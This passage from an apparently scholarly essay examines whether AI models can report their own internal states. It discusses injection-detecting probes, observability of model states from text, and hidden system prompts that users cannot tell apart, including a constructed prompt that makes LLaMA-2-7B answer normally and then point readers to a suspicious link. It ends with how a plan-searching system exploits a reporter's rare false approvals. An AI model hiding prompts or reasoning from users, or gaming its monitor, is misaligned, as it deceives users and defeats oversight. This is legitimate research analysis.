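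Merlo defends the doctrine that each person knows her own mind better than anyone else does. Current models often lack this advantage. The probe in *Inside-Out* judged answers better than the models did, and the probe on an early version of OLMo detected injections when the model was only guessing. Merlo restricts the doctrine to normal circumstances, which might exclude cases where a model fails to report an artificial injection. The restriction less easily excludes cases where a model fails to use its own evidence about who wrote a book.

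### What the text alone reveals

Most users can see only a model's text, not its activations. Control theory, the engineering study of systems that change over time, provides concepts for describing what they could learn from that text. A system is observable if its outputs determine the state it started in, and reconstructible if they determine its current state. Liu and colleagues asked whether a language model could produce the same text through different sequences of internal states.

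If no part of the context is hidden, a model's internal states cannot be private to it, because anyone with the weights can recompute them by running the model on the same tokens. Even a user who did not see the original prompt will eventually have all the tokens needed to do this, because the context has a limited length and new output pushes the prompt out.

A hidden system prompt, which a provider adds to the context without showing it to the user, can prevent a model from reporting what it represents. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B 100 hidden prompts, each one token long, and always chose the most probable next token. The largest group of prompts that led to identical text made up 35 per cent of the total for GPT-2 and 20 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B. The internal states differed within each group, but a user reading the text could not tell them apart.

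Liu and colleagues reduced the largest group of indistinguishable hidden prompts for GPT-2 to about 1 per cent by optimising the user's prompt to expose differences between them. But if a provider wanted to hide something, the start of an answer might not reveal it. They also constructed a hidden prompt that made LLaMA-2-7B begin its answer exactly as it would have with a harmless hidden prompt, then direct the reader to a suspicious link.

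They also prove that a model that feeds vectors rather than tokens back to itself can fail to be observable or reconstructible. This matters for any design in which a model reasons in activations without writing its reasoning down, because the user would see the final answer but not everything that went into it.

Even full observability would fall far short of self-report. If a model writes "Paris is in France", an engineer with the weights could recover its activations from the text, but an ordinary reader learns nothing about them. The reporter in *Eliciting latent knowledge* would have to translate the activations into words, a task that observability leaves to the engineer.

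### How wide the gaps are

When its premises hold, the anti-luminosity argument shows that there is a gap next to the cut-off, but the gap can be extremely thin, as it was for the steepest readout. An exact comparator would have no gap by the standard of safety.

The gaps found in experiments are much wider. The injections were very strong, so states near a cut-off cannot explain the gap between the probe and the early version of OLMo. The model closed most of that gap by the end of its training, so it had apparently gained a way to report the injected states without any training aimed at self-report. Hidden factual knowledge may be harder to bring out, and Gekhman and colleagues do not know why the gap was four times as large in Gemma as in Llama.

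Margins that come from limited discrimination can also be wide. Some models, for example, could not locate even fairly heavy dropout. Better training might narrow them, though a smooth readout would always leave some margin. A report such as "probably disturbed" would be good enough for many purposes.

Small gaps become more dangerous when a system searches for plans that its reporter will approve. Suppose a reporter wrongly approves one plan in 100,000. If the vault's system examines ten million plans, the reporter will wrongly approve about 100, and the system will choose one of those if they have the most attractive forecasts. A reporter that can suspend judgement offers some protection, because people can reject every plan on which it does so. They will also reject some plans that would have kept the diamond safe.
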